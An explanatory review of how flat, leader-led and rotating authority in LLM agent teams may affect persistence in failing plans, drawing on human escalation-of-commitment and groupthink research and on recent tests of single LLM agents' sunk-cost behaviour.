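# How the authority structure of LLM agent teams affects persistence in failing plans

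## Agent teams, forms of authority and failing plans

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. An LLM agent uses such a model to work through a task in several steps. It uses tools such as a web search or a code editor, keeps a memory of what it has done, and may exchange messages with other agents. Several agents with a common task form an agent team, which researchers also call a multi-agent system. Programmers already use such teams. In the programming tool Claude Code, a lead agent can hand parts of a job to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel, as Osmani describes in *Claude Code Swarms* (2026).

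The agents in a team can work as equals, follow one leader, or take turns leading. This choice may affect whether the team abandons a failing plan, and either equality or leadership could plausibly help or hurt. Equals may catch one another's mistakes, but they may also persuade one another to make them. A leader may end a bad plan early, or may be the agent most attached to it.

Suppose a company asks four agents to speed up the search page of its online shop. One agent proposes rewriting the search code in a faster programming language, and the others agree. Two agents start on the rewrite, a third prepares the server, and the fourth tests each piece as it arrives. Six hours in, with half the code rewritten, the tester measures customers' waiting time and finds that nearly all of it comes from the database, which the rewrite does not change.

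### Who may do what

The tester's finding changes nothing until some agent acts on it. The team's authority structure (the rules on which agent may decide, instruct, reject work or stop the task) determines which agent that can be. Five powers matter here, and they need not go together:

- **Deciding**: choosing between plans, in this case between the rewrite and a repair to the database.
- **Instructing**: telling another agent what to do next.
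- **Rejecting work**: sending a piece back and obliging its author to redo it.
- **Speaking last**: giving a view after reading everyone else's, with no reply to follow.
- **Stopping**: ending the task, or one line of work within it, before it is complete.

A flat group gives its members equal say and decides by consensus or vote. In a leader-led team one agent gives instructions, makes the final decision, or does both. Under rotating authority the power to lead or decide passes between agents during the task, for instance on a schedule or at the end of each stage. In their typical versions the three forms distribute the powers like this:

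| Power | Flat group | Leader-led team | Rotating authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | All members, by consensus or vote | The leader, who may overrule the rest | Whoever leads at the time |
| Instructing | Nobody; members can only ask | The leader | Whoever leads at the time |
| Rejecting work | The group, by vote, if anyone | The leader, if the rules allow it | The current leader, who may be judging a predecessor's work |
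| Speaking last | No fixed member | Usually the leader | Whoever leads at the end |
| Stopping | The group, by consensus or vote | The leader | The current leader |

The last row matters most for a failing plan. When every choice goes to a vote, an agent that alone has seen the bad news cannot halt the work alone. In the shop example, the tester needs two of the other three agents to vote with it. A leader can stop the rewrite at once if it accepts the tester's finding, but if it doesn't, it can keep all four agents working on the rewrite whatever the other three think.

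Experiments combine the powers in different ways. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) uses both flat and leader-led teams. The flat teams have three, five or seven agents. Each agent first answers a question independently, then reads the others' answers in a shared memory and revises its own. After two to four rounds, the majority decides. The leader-led teams have one leader and either three subordinates or two managers and four subordinates. The leader starts by giving the agents separate instructions, such as to look for counterexamples, and refines them in later rounds. At the end, it reads all the answers and may override the majority. This leader instructs, speaks last and decides, so any of the three powers could explain a difference between the two kinds of team.

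It could also come from communication topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, which is separate from authority. Muralidharan and colleagues changed both together, because in their study equal agents read one another's answers directly, while subordinate agents report upwards.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares two teams that have the same communication links but differ in whether the Manager can require revisions. Both teams write business reports about laptops and have the same five roles: Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager. Every agent reads and adds to one shared "blackboard". In the flat team, the Manager passes work along in a set order and may comment on it, but under its prompt it has no authority to reject anything. In the hierarchical team, the Manager can send work back up to twice per run, and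 the worker must revise it.

The separation is imperfect because the Manager with authority can also end the run and reviews the whole blackboard after every step, while its flat counterpart reviews only the latest piece of work. It ended 13 of 43 runs without the Critic's approval and before it had used up its two revisions. A worker would also face no penalty for ignoring the Manager. Authority among LLM agents depends on how readily the model follows instructions and on the surrounding program, which allows no revisions in the flat version.

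Topology can also vary while authority stays the same. If the four shop agents have equal votes and share one log, they all read the tester's measurement before voting. If they have equal votes but each can write only to the next agent in a chain, some may vote without having seen it. Both teams are flat, so if the second one finishes the useless rewrite, the cause may be the missing message rather than the equal votes.

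### When a plan is failing

A plan is failing if its expected future value is lower than that of an available alternative, including stopping. This value is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the value of the resources still needed. A plan that runs into trouble is not failing under this definition if it is still the best option available.

Suppose the shop team has spent 10 units on plan A, the rewrite. Finishing it would take 6 more units and give a 30% chance of gaining 15. Switching to plan B, the database repair, would take 8 units and give a 70% chance of the same gain.

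- Finish A: 0.30 × 15 − 6 = **−1.5**
- Switch to B: 0.70 × 15 − 8 = **+2.5**
- Stop: **0**

The 10 units appear in neither sum. They are a sunk cost: no later choice can recover them. Subtracting them from every line gives −11.5, −7.5 and −10, which leaves the order and the gaps between the options exactly as they were. That is why Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry, advise decision makers to ignore sunk costs and pick whatever pays best from now on. (Formal rules for when to abandon a plan refine this comparison, for example by pricing in the value of waiting for more evidence, but they look forward as well.)

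Whether a plan is failing depends on the alternative as well as the plan itself. If A's chance of success were 50%, finishing it would be worth +1.5, which is better than stopping, but A would still be a failing plan because B is worth more. A's chance of success would have to be about 57% for it to be worth as much as B.

Past work counts when it affects the future. The half-written code may be why finishing takes only 6 more units, but the calculation already includes those 6. An agent that argues "we are halfway there" might be making a fair point about the work remaining or might be appealing to the 10 units already used, and one has to do the arithmetic to find out which.

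Escalation of commitment is narrower than persistence. It means continuing a failing plan, or adding resources to it, because of earlier investment in it. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, and they note that putting more into a struggling investment is often the right decision. If the database repair turned out to be impossible and the rewrite's chances rose to 50%, the shop team would be right to finish the rewrite despite the day's setbacks.

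A team that carries on because it does not know the plan is failing is not escalating either, though its behaviour looks the same from outside. The tester's message may never have reached the others, or the evidence may have been unclear when they chose. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) models how projects get further funding. In the model, spending runs past the point where benefits equal costs, although nobody makes a decision error. An experiment on escalation therefore has to show not only that the agents persisted, but also that they had the bad news and that earlier investment kept them going, since deference to a leader or to the majority could have the same effect.

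The opposite mistake is to give up too early. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) calls persisting with a failing project a commission error and abandoning a promising one an omission error. A drug company makes a commission error when it pushes an expensive compound through trials despite poor early results, and an omission error when it cancels a compound and a competitor then succeeds with a similar one. Omission errors are harder to count because people seldom find out how a cancelled project would have turned out, so a team that is quick to stop may make fewer commission errors but more omission errors that go unnoticed.

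### Staw's investment task

The organisational researcher Barry Staw published the standard laboratory test for escalation in 1976. The task varies personal responsibility and the consequences of the decision, both of which appear in the subtitle of his earlier working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974).

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's case materials and printed the figures. Each participant plays an executive of a declining company. Over ten years, its two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, have each gone from annual earnings of about $15 million to a small loss. The participant must give all of a $10 million research budget to one division. Five years later in the story, one division has returned to profit, at $1.28 million a year, and the other is losing $4.16 million. Half the participants learn that they funded the recovering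 division, and half that they funded the losing one. All participants then divide another $20 million between the two in any proportion.

The participants described so far have high responsibility. The others start at the second decision and learn that somebody else allocated the first $10 million. Within each of these groups, some participants see good results and others see bad ones, which makes four groups in all. Participants with bad results see the same kind of figures whether or not they made the first choice, so if the responsible ones put more into the failing division, the likely reason is that they made that choice.

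Staw found that participants who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, back into their division after bad results, compared with 46.0% after good results. The tendency was weaker among those who had not made the first choice. Later researchers have adapted the task many times, and Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave it to a language model in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

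The first problem with relying on this result is that the right choice is unknown. Participants saw past earnings but not the return on the next dollar, so they could not do the kind of calculation set out above. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a rational person could have backed either division, and in one of their own experiments 61% of participants said afterwards that more information would have been desirable. Staw's figures show that people treated the same choice differently depending on its history, but not that anyone lost money by doing so.

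The other problem is that the effect has not replicated reliably. Armstrong and colleagues moved the task from research spending to advertising and product design and tested 365 business students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. On average, the students reinvested about as much after bad results (54.1%) as after good ones (55.2%). Armstrong and colleagues also cite Singer and Singer's direct replication of Staw's strongest condition, in which 96 participants reinvested 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

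Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's original scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Responsibility made no difference, and people invested more in the division that was doing better. The study left out a step in which Staw's responsible participants briefly justified their first choice, and that step may have helped commit them to it. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its *Knee-deep in the big muddy* record, lists this study as a failed replication and one other as mixed. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

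Even when people who chose a plan persist with it more than people who inherited it, responsibility may not be the cause. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who chose a division usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit the choice include both those who like it and those who do not. On that reading, choosers persist because they still prefer the division, not because they need to justify their past choice. Agents in a team often run on the same underlying model, so a second agent that would have picked the same plan may stick with it as firmly as the first, even though it was never responsible for the choice.

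The human figures vary widely between studies, so Staw's 64.8% is a poor benchmark for other results. An experiment that adapts the task needs its own comparison group.

### Amplifying and dampening

The natural baseline for a team is one of its own members working alone. An authority structure amplifies persistence if the team continues failing plans more often than a single member does with the same evidence, and dampens it if less often. For example, if a lone agent continues 20% of failing plans, a structure under which the team continues 35% amplifies persistence, and one under which it continues 10% dampens it.

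Experimenters need to measure how often a single agent persists in a failing plan, because they cannot safely infer a team's behaviour from that of its members, or the reverse. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that good conduct in individual agents does not always carry over to teams. Comparing two kinds of team does not provide this baseline. If a flat group persisted in 35% of cases, a leader-led team in 25% and a single agent in 20%, a comparison of the two teams alone would make the leader look like a safeguard, even though the leader-led team persisted more often than the single agent.

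Majority voting can lower or raise a team's error rate even without discussion. Suppose three agents independently judge a failing plan, each wrongly votes to continue it with probability *q*, and the majority decides. The group then errs with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. Voting thus reduces an error rate of 20% to 10.4%, but raises one of 60% to 64.8%. If the agents always err on the same cases, perhaps because they run on the same model, the group's error rate is still *q*. It is also *q* if one agent leads and decides alone.

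Studies should report the rate of premature stopping alongside the rate of persistence. A team that drops every plan at the first bad test result never continues a failing one, so it would get a perfect score if only persistence were measured. If a change in authority structure cuts persistence in failing plans from 20% to 10% but raises the share of sound plans abandoned from 5% to 40%, it has mostly made the team quicker to give up on plans in general.

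## What experiments on human groups found

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how groups as well as individuals handle failing investments, usually with some version of Staw's task. In 1984, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman found that groups that had made the first choice put more into the failing division than groups that had inherited it, as Staw had found with individuals. Rutledge, in *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, also found that groups escalate when they are responsible for the earlier decision. The study varied how information was framed (for example, whether the same prospects look like possible gains or possible losses). Framing influenced the groups' decisions, and it may also change how much responsibility matters.

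*Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (Seibert and Goltz, 2001) tested whether groups do worse than individuals deciding alone, which neither of the earlier results shows. Individuals and three-person groups made a series of allocations in a modified version of Staw's case. The groups gave more to the failing course of action than the individuals did, but only after repeated decisions. Seibert and Goltz had predicted both results from the choice shift, the tendency of groups to settle on a more extreme option than their members would choose alone. A small shift in each round could add up to a large difference, which an experiment with a single reinvestment would miss.

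The researcher Donald Hantula reported a similar result in an interview published by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels. Business students persisted more in escalation when they decided in groups than when they decided alone, and it made no difference whether the group's members had worked together before.

Smith, Tindale and Steiner (1998), in *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations*, also compared individuals with groups and found that sunk costs swayed both. Majorities swayed by sunk costs had more power over the group's decision than minorities that reasoned well, although any member who works out the future costs and gains can show the others the calculation. In the shop example, three agents attached to the rewrite would usually prevail over the tester, even though the tester has the better argument.

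*Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Whyte, 1993) uses prospect theory to explain why a group might exaggerate its members' error. The theory holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Whyte had earlier used this idea to explain group fiascos, according to *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993). If stopping looks like a certain loss and continuing looks like a chance to avoid it, most members will lean towards continuing. Discussion then pushes the group further in that direction, and pressure for uniformity brings the doubters along. The same process should make a group quicker to quit if most of its members start out wanting to stop.

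In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked each participant how to divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's view. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A team of agents that share one underlying model may be able to assign a devil's advocate but lack real disagreement.

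Most of the evidence on escalation comes from experiments with hypothetical investments. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, hardly any experiments have tested the effect of responsibility when participants' choices had real consequences.

### Rules for reaching agreement

The groups described so far differed from individuals in size, discussion and voting all at once. In *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making*, Kameda and Sugimori (1993) varied only the decision rule. They ran two experiments on entrapment, which is much the same behaviour as escalation, in three-person groups. They assigned each group either a majority or a unanimity rule for its first decision. The groups that had to agree unanimously became entrapped more often.

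Requiring unanimity could make a group more likely to persist in a failing plan by turning doubters into supporters. Suppose the shop team first votes three to one for the rewrite. Under majority rule, the outvoted agent doesn't have to endorse the plan, so it can argue for the database repair without contradicting itself when the tester's measurement arrives. Under unanimity, the team cannot start until that agent agrees. The agent may come up with reasons for the rewrite before agreeing, and the final decision then looks as if nobody had objected. Reaching unanimity can also take longer, so the group has more effort invested in the choice.

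The results from Hantula's students fit this account, since escalation was higher in groups whose members' own choices differed more from the group's decision. This is only a correlation, and those groups may have differed in other ways. Unanimity also does not always harm decisions. *Hierarchies and decision-making in groups* (Bessey, 2020) cites an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which a unanimity rule improved both communication and rationality in choices between lotteries.

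Kameda and Sugimori's rule governed the choice of a plan. A team also needs a rule for abandoning one, and there the effect of unanimity depends on what happens if the members disagree. Suppose three members each conclude, independently and with probability 0.6, that the team should stop:

- If stopping needs all three, the team stops with probability 0.6³ = **21.6%**.
- If it needs a majority, the team stops with probability **64.8%**, the same figure as for three voters who each err 60% of the time.
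- If continuing needs all three, so that any one member can stop the work, the team stops with probability 1 − 0.4³ = **93.6%**.

The members have the same opinions in all three cases, so we can't predict much about persistence from "decide by consensus" without knowing whether the plan continues or ends when there is no consensus. The third rule would also make the team abandon sound plans more often.

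Close votes can also be hard to reverse. Esade's *What game theory can tell us about group decision-making* describes a mathematical model of committees in which some members are loyal to the earlier decision. Escalation never stops once it has begun if the majority is so thin that each loyal member can affect the vote. Outside advice helps because outsiders are more willing to give negative feedback early. The result about thin majorities comes from a model, not from observed committees, but it is a reason not to assume that a 3–2 vote for a failing plan will soon reverse.

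Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor's *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making* (2016) reports the human experiment closest to a comparison of flat and leader-led teams. The 233 participants were professionals with project management experience. Some groups used a collaborative rule, in which members shared opinions and had an equal part in the decision. Others used a consultative rule, in which one member decided after hearing the rest. Six tasks measured escalation after an investment of either money or time. The collaborative groups escalated more than the consultative groups when the investment was money, and less when it was time.

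So neither rule was safer overall. In an earlier study of 176 groups, *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* by Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013), the collaborative rule did more to raise a group's reasoning above that of its members, which makes this result more surprising. Evidently, a group that reasons better on a range of problems does not always escalate less on a particular one.

### Groupthink and the directive leader

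Kameda and Sugimori linked their work to groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a group's members want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Janis developed the idea in the 1970s from policy fiascos such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions that turned out well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

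Groupthink, in this account, requires a cohesive group. It becomes more likely when the group is isolated, its members are alike, it has no methodical procedure, or its leader promotes a favourite option. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of improving on the leader's proposal. Under groupthink, members keep doubts to themselves, explain away warnings and put pressure on dissenters. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from bad news. One result is that the group fails to re-examine the option it first preferred, which is how groupthink would lead a team to persist in a failing plan.

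The claim about leaders has the strongest support from laboratory experiments. Flowers (1977) trained the leaders of four-person groups to be either directive or participative and gave the groups a case about a school in crisis. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and shared less of the information in the case, according to the review of this experiment in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992). Leana (1985) gave groups 20 minutes to choose which of five employees to lay off. Groups with directive leaders again discussed fewer solutions. They also tended to accept the leader's preferred solution when the leader stated it early, although members privately agreed with it less, as Esser (1998) notes in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

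Aldag and Fuller object that this support comes partly from the definitions. A directive leader is defined as one who pushes a view and discourages the group from exploring others, so finding that the group explores fewer views adds little. They also argue that no study had tested Janis's full model and that none had produced results fully consistent with it. Cohesion, which Janis considered essential, had no consistent effect. Most of the favourable evidence came from looking back at fiascos, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too.

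Turner and colleagues add that earlier experiments had failed to show that Janis's conditions make decisions worse. They tried to produce that effect with 180 students in 60 three-person groups. Each group had to solve an assembly-line problem in which work piled up at an ageing employee's station. Independent coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. To create a threat, the experimenters told some groups that a camera was filming them and that training classes would see the tapes of groups that worked badly. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a shared name and asked them to list what their members had in common. The other groups listed how their members differed.

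| Average quality of solution (1 to 7) | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threat** | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| **High threat** | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and the groups' own reports of symptoms such as self-censorship did not follow the predicted pattern. In a later experiment, Turner and colleagues gave some cohesive, threatened groups a distraction they could blame for a poor result. These groups made better decisions than threatened groups without this excuse. Turner and colleagues conclude that groupthink is a joint effort to protect the group's image.

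The experiment measured the quality of one decision, and no group received bad news about a plan it had already adopted. The studies of directive leaders have the same limit. They show that a leader can reduce the number of options a group considers, which could make it harder to leave a failing plan, but they do not show that groups stay with one longer.

### Powerful leaders and fixed hierarchies

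A leader can suppress discussion without intending to. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) tested the effect of making leaders feel powerful. In their first study, 20 student teams simulated a climb of Mount Everest, with each member given different information about matters such as weather, health and supplies. Before the climb, half the leaders wrote about a time they had power over someone. Their teammates estimated that these leaders talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Their teams reached 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

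In the second study, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. All members received the same 45 clues, and eight more clues were each given to only one member, so a team was unlikely to identify the culprit unless its members shared what they alone knew. Among teams whose leader wore a "LEADER" tag, 25% found the culprit if the leader had written about power and 75% if the leader had written about grocery shopping. Without the tag, the success rates were similar, at 54.5% and 61.5% respectively. Tost and colleagues infer that people who feel powerful try to dominate with or without a formal title, but that others defer to them only if they have one.

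The most successful teams had tagged leaders who had written about shopping, so these figures do not show that having a leader is harmful. They suggest that harm comes when a leader dominates the discussion and teammates allow it. In the third study, with 38 teams of four, no team whose leader felt powerful picked the best job candidate, compared with 56% of teams under other leaders. The gap disappeared when the instructions reminded leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. The groups in each comparison were small, and Harvard University has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, so the results need independent replication.

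Bessey's experiment tested how the power to make the final decision affects a group's choices. In 32 three-person groups, the members discussed each task and then either took a majority vote or left the final choice to a leader. The leader was the oldest member, the winner of a financial quiz, an elected member or one drawn at random. Having a leader, and how that leader was chosen, did not significantly affect how cautiously the groups chose between lotteries. On problems with a correct answer, leaders chosen by quiz did best and voting groups did worst. Who leads a group may therefore matter more than whether it has a leader, at least when the leader hears the other members before deciding.

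*New Research Reveals the Power of Hierarchy in High-Pressure Situations* (Columbia Business School, 2015) summarises a study by Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions over a century. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures had more climbers reach the summit, but also had more climbers die. The pattern held for groups but not for solo expeditions, which suggests that it came from how the groups worked. The researchers think hierarchy improves coordination but keeps junior members from speaking up about danger.

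Of the hierarchy studies, this one is the most relevant to persistence, because an expedition in trouble can turn back. A team that presses on too long might well record both more summits and more deaths. But the study counted outcomes and did not record whether each team had seen that its plan was failing. Deaths could also come from poor preparation or a bad decision early in the climb. The study also measured the values of the climbers' countries, so it does not show which members of an expedition could order a retreat.

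*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and scored slightly lower on viability, the capacity to keep working together (−0.11). The first correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Greer and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict. The harm was greater when members' skills differed and when positions in the hierarchy could change, while hierarchy was more helpful on ambiguous tasks. Performance is an average over everything a team does, so hierarchy could have little effect on it and still have a large effect on how a team handles a failing plan.

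### What to expect of each form of team

The human evidence suggests that a flat group will amplify its members' support for a failing plan when most of them favour it, and that this effect will grow over repeated decisions. A group that had to agree unanimously on the plan should find it harder to abandon than one that adopted it by majority vote. Disagreement should help if the minority can keep arguing its case, but the results from Smith and colleagues' groups suggest that one well-reasoned objection will often lose. Group size could also matter. *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment* reports three experiments in which increasing team size reduced each member's psychological commitment, though a less committed member can still vote to continue.

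In a leader-led team, a leader that chose the plan and defends it before the others report should increase persistence, while one that did not choose it and hears the evidence first could reduce it. Curseu and colleagues directly compared escalation under shared and individual decision-making. They found opposite results for money and time, so their study gives no reason to expect that one form will always do better.

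Rotating authority has the least support from these studies. A new leader should drop an inherited plan more readily if escalation comes from responsibility for the plan, but not necessarily if it comes from a preference for the plan, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest it does. Greer and colleagues' finding about changeable hierarchies suggests that rotation may also cause conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations*, which covers 3,198 teams, found that teams that share leadership tend to perform better, but sharing leadership is different from taking turns at it.

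Some of these predictions rest on human motives. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists the need to justify oneself and the social damage of admitting failure among the pressures that may lead people to escalate. People may also want to avoid regret, which *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* treats as central. Turner and colleagues' groups did better when they had a face-saving excuse. An LLM agent has no career to protect and may never meet its teammates again, so it might abandon a plan more easily than a person would. But it learned from the writing of people who had such motives, so it might repeat their arguments.

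Other causes of persistence don't depend on anyone's motives. A majority can outvote the one member who has the right answer, a member can fail to share decisive information, and a rule can require everyone's consent to stop. These causes depend on the team's rules and messages, so they are more likely than the other human findings to apply to LLM agents.

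## Whether a single agent sticks with a failing plan

How often a lone LLM agent continues a failing plan depends heavily on the test. A model may ignore past spending completely when it is told, in a short description of a project, that the prospects are poor. But when agents have to discover the failure themselves during a task, some models continue far too long and others give up too soon.

### Textbook sunk-cost questions

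In the simplest test, researchers describe a project in trouble, with or without a sentence about earlier investment, and ask whether to continue. The sunk-cost effect is the difference in how often the answer is yes between the two versions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, such questions and used a human effect of about 35 percentage points as the benchmark.

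A model's answers to a famous experiment are hard to interpret, because its training text probably included descriptions of the experiment and its results. Bose therefore tested both the textbook scenario and an invented project with the same structure, in prompts that either named the effect under study or presented the question as routine work. Bose also gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none, which made twelve conditions with 160 answers in each. The sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and under 2 points in the other three.

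The same variations did change the size of the framing effect, which is how much the model's choices depended on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. On the textbook scenario, the effect was 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment and 62 points when it did. With an invented scenario and the experiment named, it was 79 points. So the model can reproduce a known human bias when the prompt names the experiment, but it never did so for sunk costs. The invented projects also make it unlikely that the model was reciting a memorised answer to a particular question, though it may have learned a general rule to ignore sunk costs and applied it to those projects.

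But the questions were easy because they told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If that is enough to make it quit almost every time, mentioning past spending can have little effect on how often it quits. Bose's result means that past spending did not override a clear statement that the plan was failing. The questions did not test whether the model could have worked that out from raw results.

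Evidence from other models is mixed. Barkett and colleagues saw little escalation when a model did Staw's task alone, and Bose cites tests by Pagliaro in which eight models showed weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. But *CogBias* (2026) cites Malberg and colleagues, who found that models recommended continuing failing projects when the text mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

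### A history of dead ends

In a harder test, the agent must find out for itself that its approach is not working. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 200 small fictional worlds for such a test, each with 19 to 29 short documents for an agent to search and read. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer through the curator's delegation, name and biography, while another chain of documents goes through the organising committee and does not reach it.

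The agent starts with a record of ten searches along the dead end and their results. It then gets 12 actions, each a search or a document opening. Xiao and Yu counted a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

A long history might by itself make an agent less likely to switch. To separate out that effect, Xiao and Yu gave the same agents a neutral history of ten searches that returned only irrelevant documents, in the same format as the dead-end history and nearly the same length. Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history therefore accounted for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounted for the other 63.5.

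| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead ends | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
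| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Eight of the nine models switched significantly less after the dead ends, though the drop was small for most of them. A more capable model is not necessarily quicker to change course. The drop for Claude Opus 5 was about twice that for the smaller Haiku 4.5, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

Xiao and Yu also presented the same dead-end steps as written notes, and told the agent that either it or a previous assistant had written them. Who the agent was told wrote the notes made no detectable difference in any of the ten models they tested. Staw argued that people stick with an initial choice because they are responsible for it. The agents' behaviour did not depend on whose choice it was, so the content of the record is more likely to explain their persistence.

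The instructions may also be part of the explanation. After the pre-written searches, the agent received an instruction to continue its investigation from where it had left off. An obedient agent could take that as an order to pursue the same line of investigation.

In an exploratory version without a pre-written record, Xiao and Yu rigged the search tool so that the agent's own first five searches favoured the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 12.5% of trials, but switched away from the dead end in 96% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a normal search in 38.8% of trials and switched in about half of those. Many trials ended before the agent had a real chance to change course, so an overall switch rate from this version would mix persistence with finishing early.

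### The fishing-net game

The dead-end work in the search test was worthless, but in most projects unfinished work has some value, and the agent has to judge whether it is enough to justify continuing. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game psychologists had developed to study persistence in people.

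The player fills fishing nets over 300 rounds. Each round offers some quantity of crab, octopus and fish, and the player takes one. A net holds only one kind of animal, so taking a different kind empties it. A full net earns a point. The quantities offered change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump, which can make it worthwhile to abandon a half-full net.

Suppose a net with room for 33 units contains 20 units of crab when the crab offer falls to 1 per round and the octopus offer rises to 6. If the offers stay at those levels, finishing the crab net takes 13 more rounds and filling a new one with octopus takes 6, so the player should switch. If the crab offer were 3, finishing the crab net would take 5 more rounds, so the player should stay.

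Molinaro and colleagues calculated the value of abandoning the current net at each point in the game. A player's indifference point is the value at which they are equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero. A positive value means the player holds on too long, and a negative value means they switch too early. Each model played 40 games.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
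|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely to be scored. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of the 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, had the opposite problem and gave up nets it should have finished.

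Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human players. Molinaro and colleagues note that the human data were public, so Gemini may have trained on them. Qwen3 32B persisted about as long as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it made worse choices when it switched. A team could have the same weakness, since leaving a failing plan helps only if the next one is better.

These scores may not hold for newer models. They may also change if the same models reason for longer, since Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort. A high indifference point may arise because the player values the animals already in the net for their own sake, or because it misjudges how long the net will take to fill.

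### Settling on one interpretation

An agent can also settle on one reading of its task so early that it never faces an obvious choice between continuing and stopping. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, which could search for documents, 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard question set, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that it computes while producing text. They measured how closely these lists matched across the ten runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

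If the runs have settled on the same course by the fourth step, their hidden states should be similar at that point and they should take similar numbers of steps overall. Mehta and Datta found a moderate correlation of −0.35 between similarity at step four and variation in the number of steps. The correlation was stronger in another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, at −0.65.

Runs that find the same documents would have similar hidden states and behave alike even without early commitment. For Llama, the similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the hidden states predicted almost nothing more. The relationship was also absent on hard questions, where early commitment would probably do the most harm.

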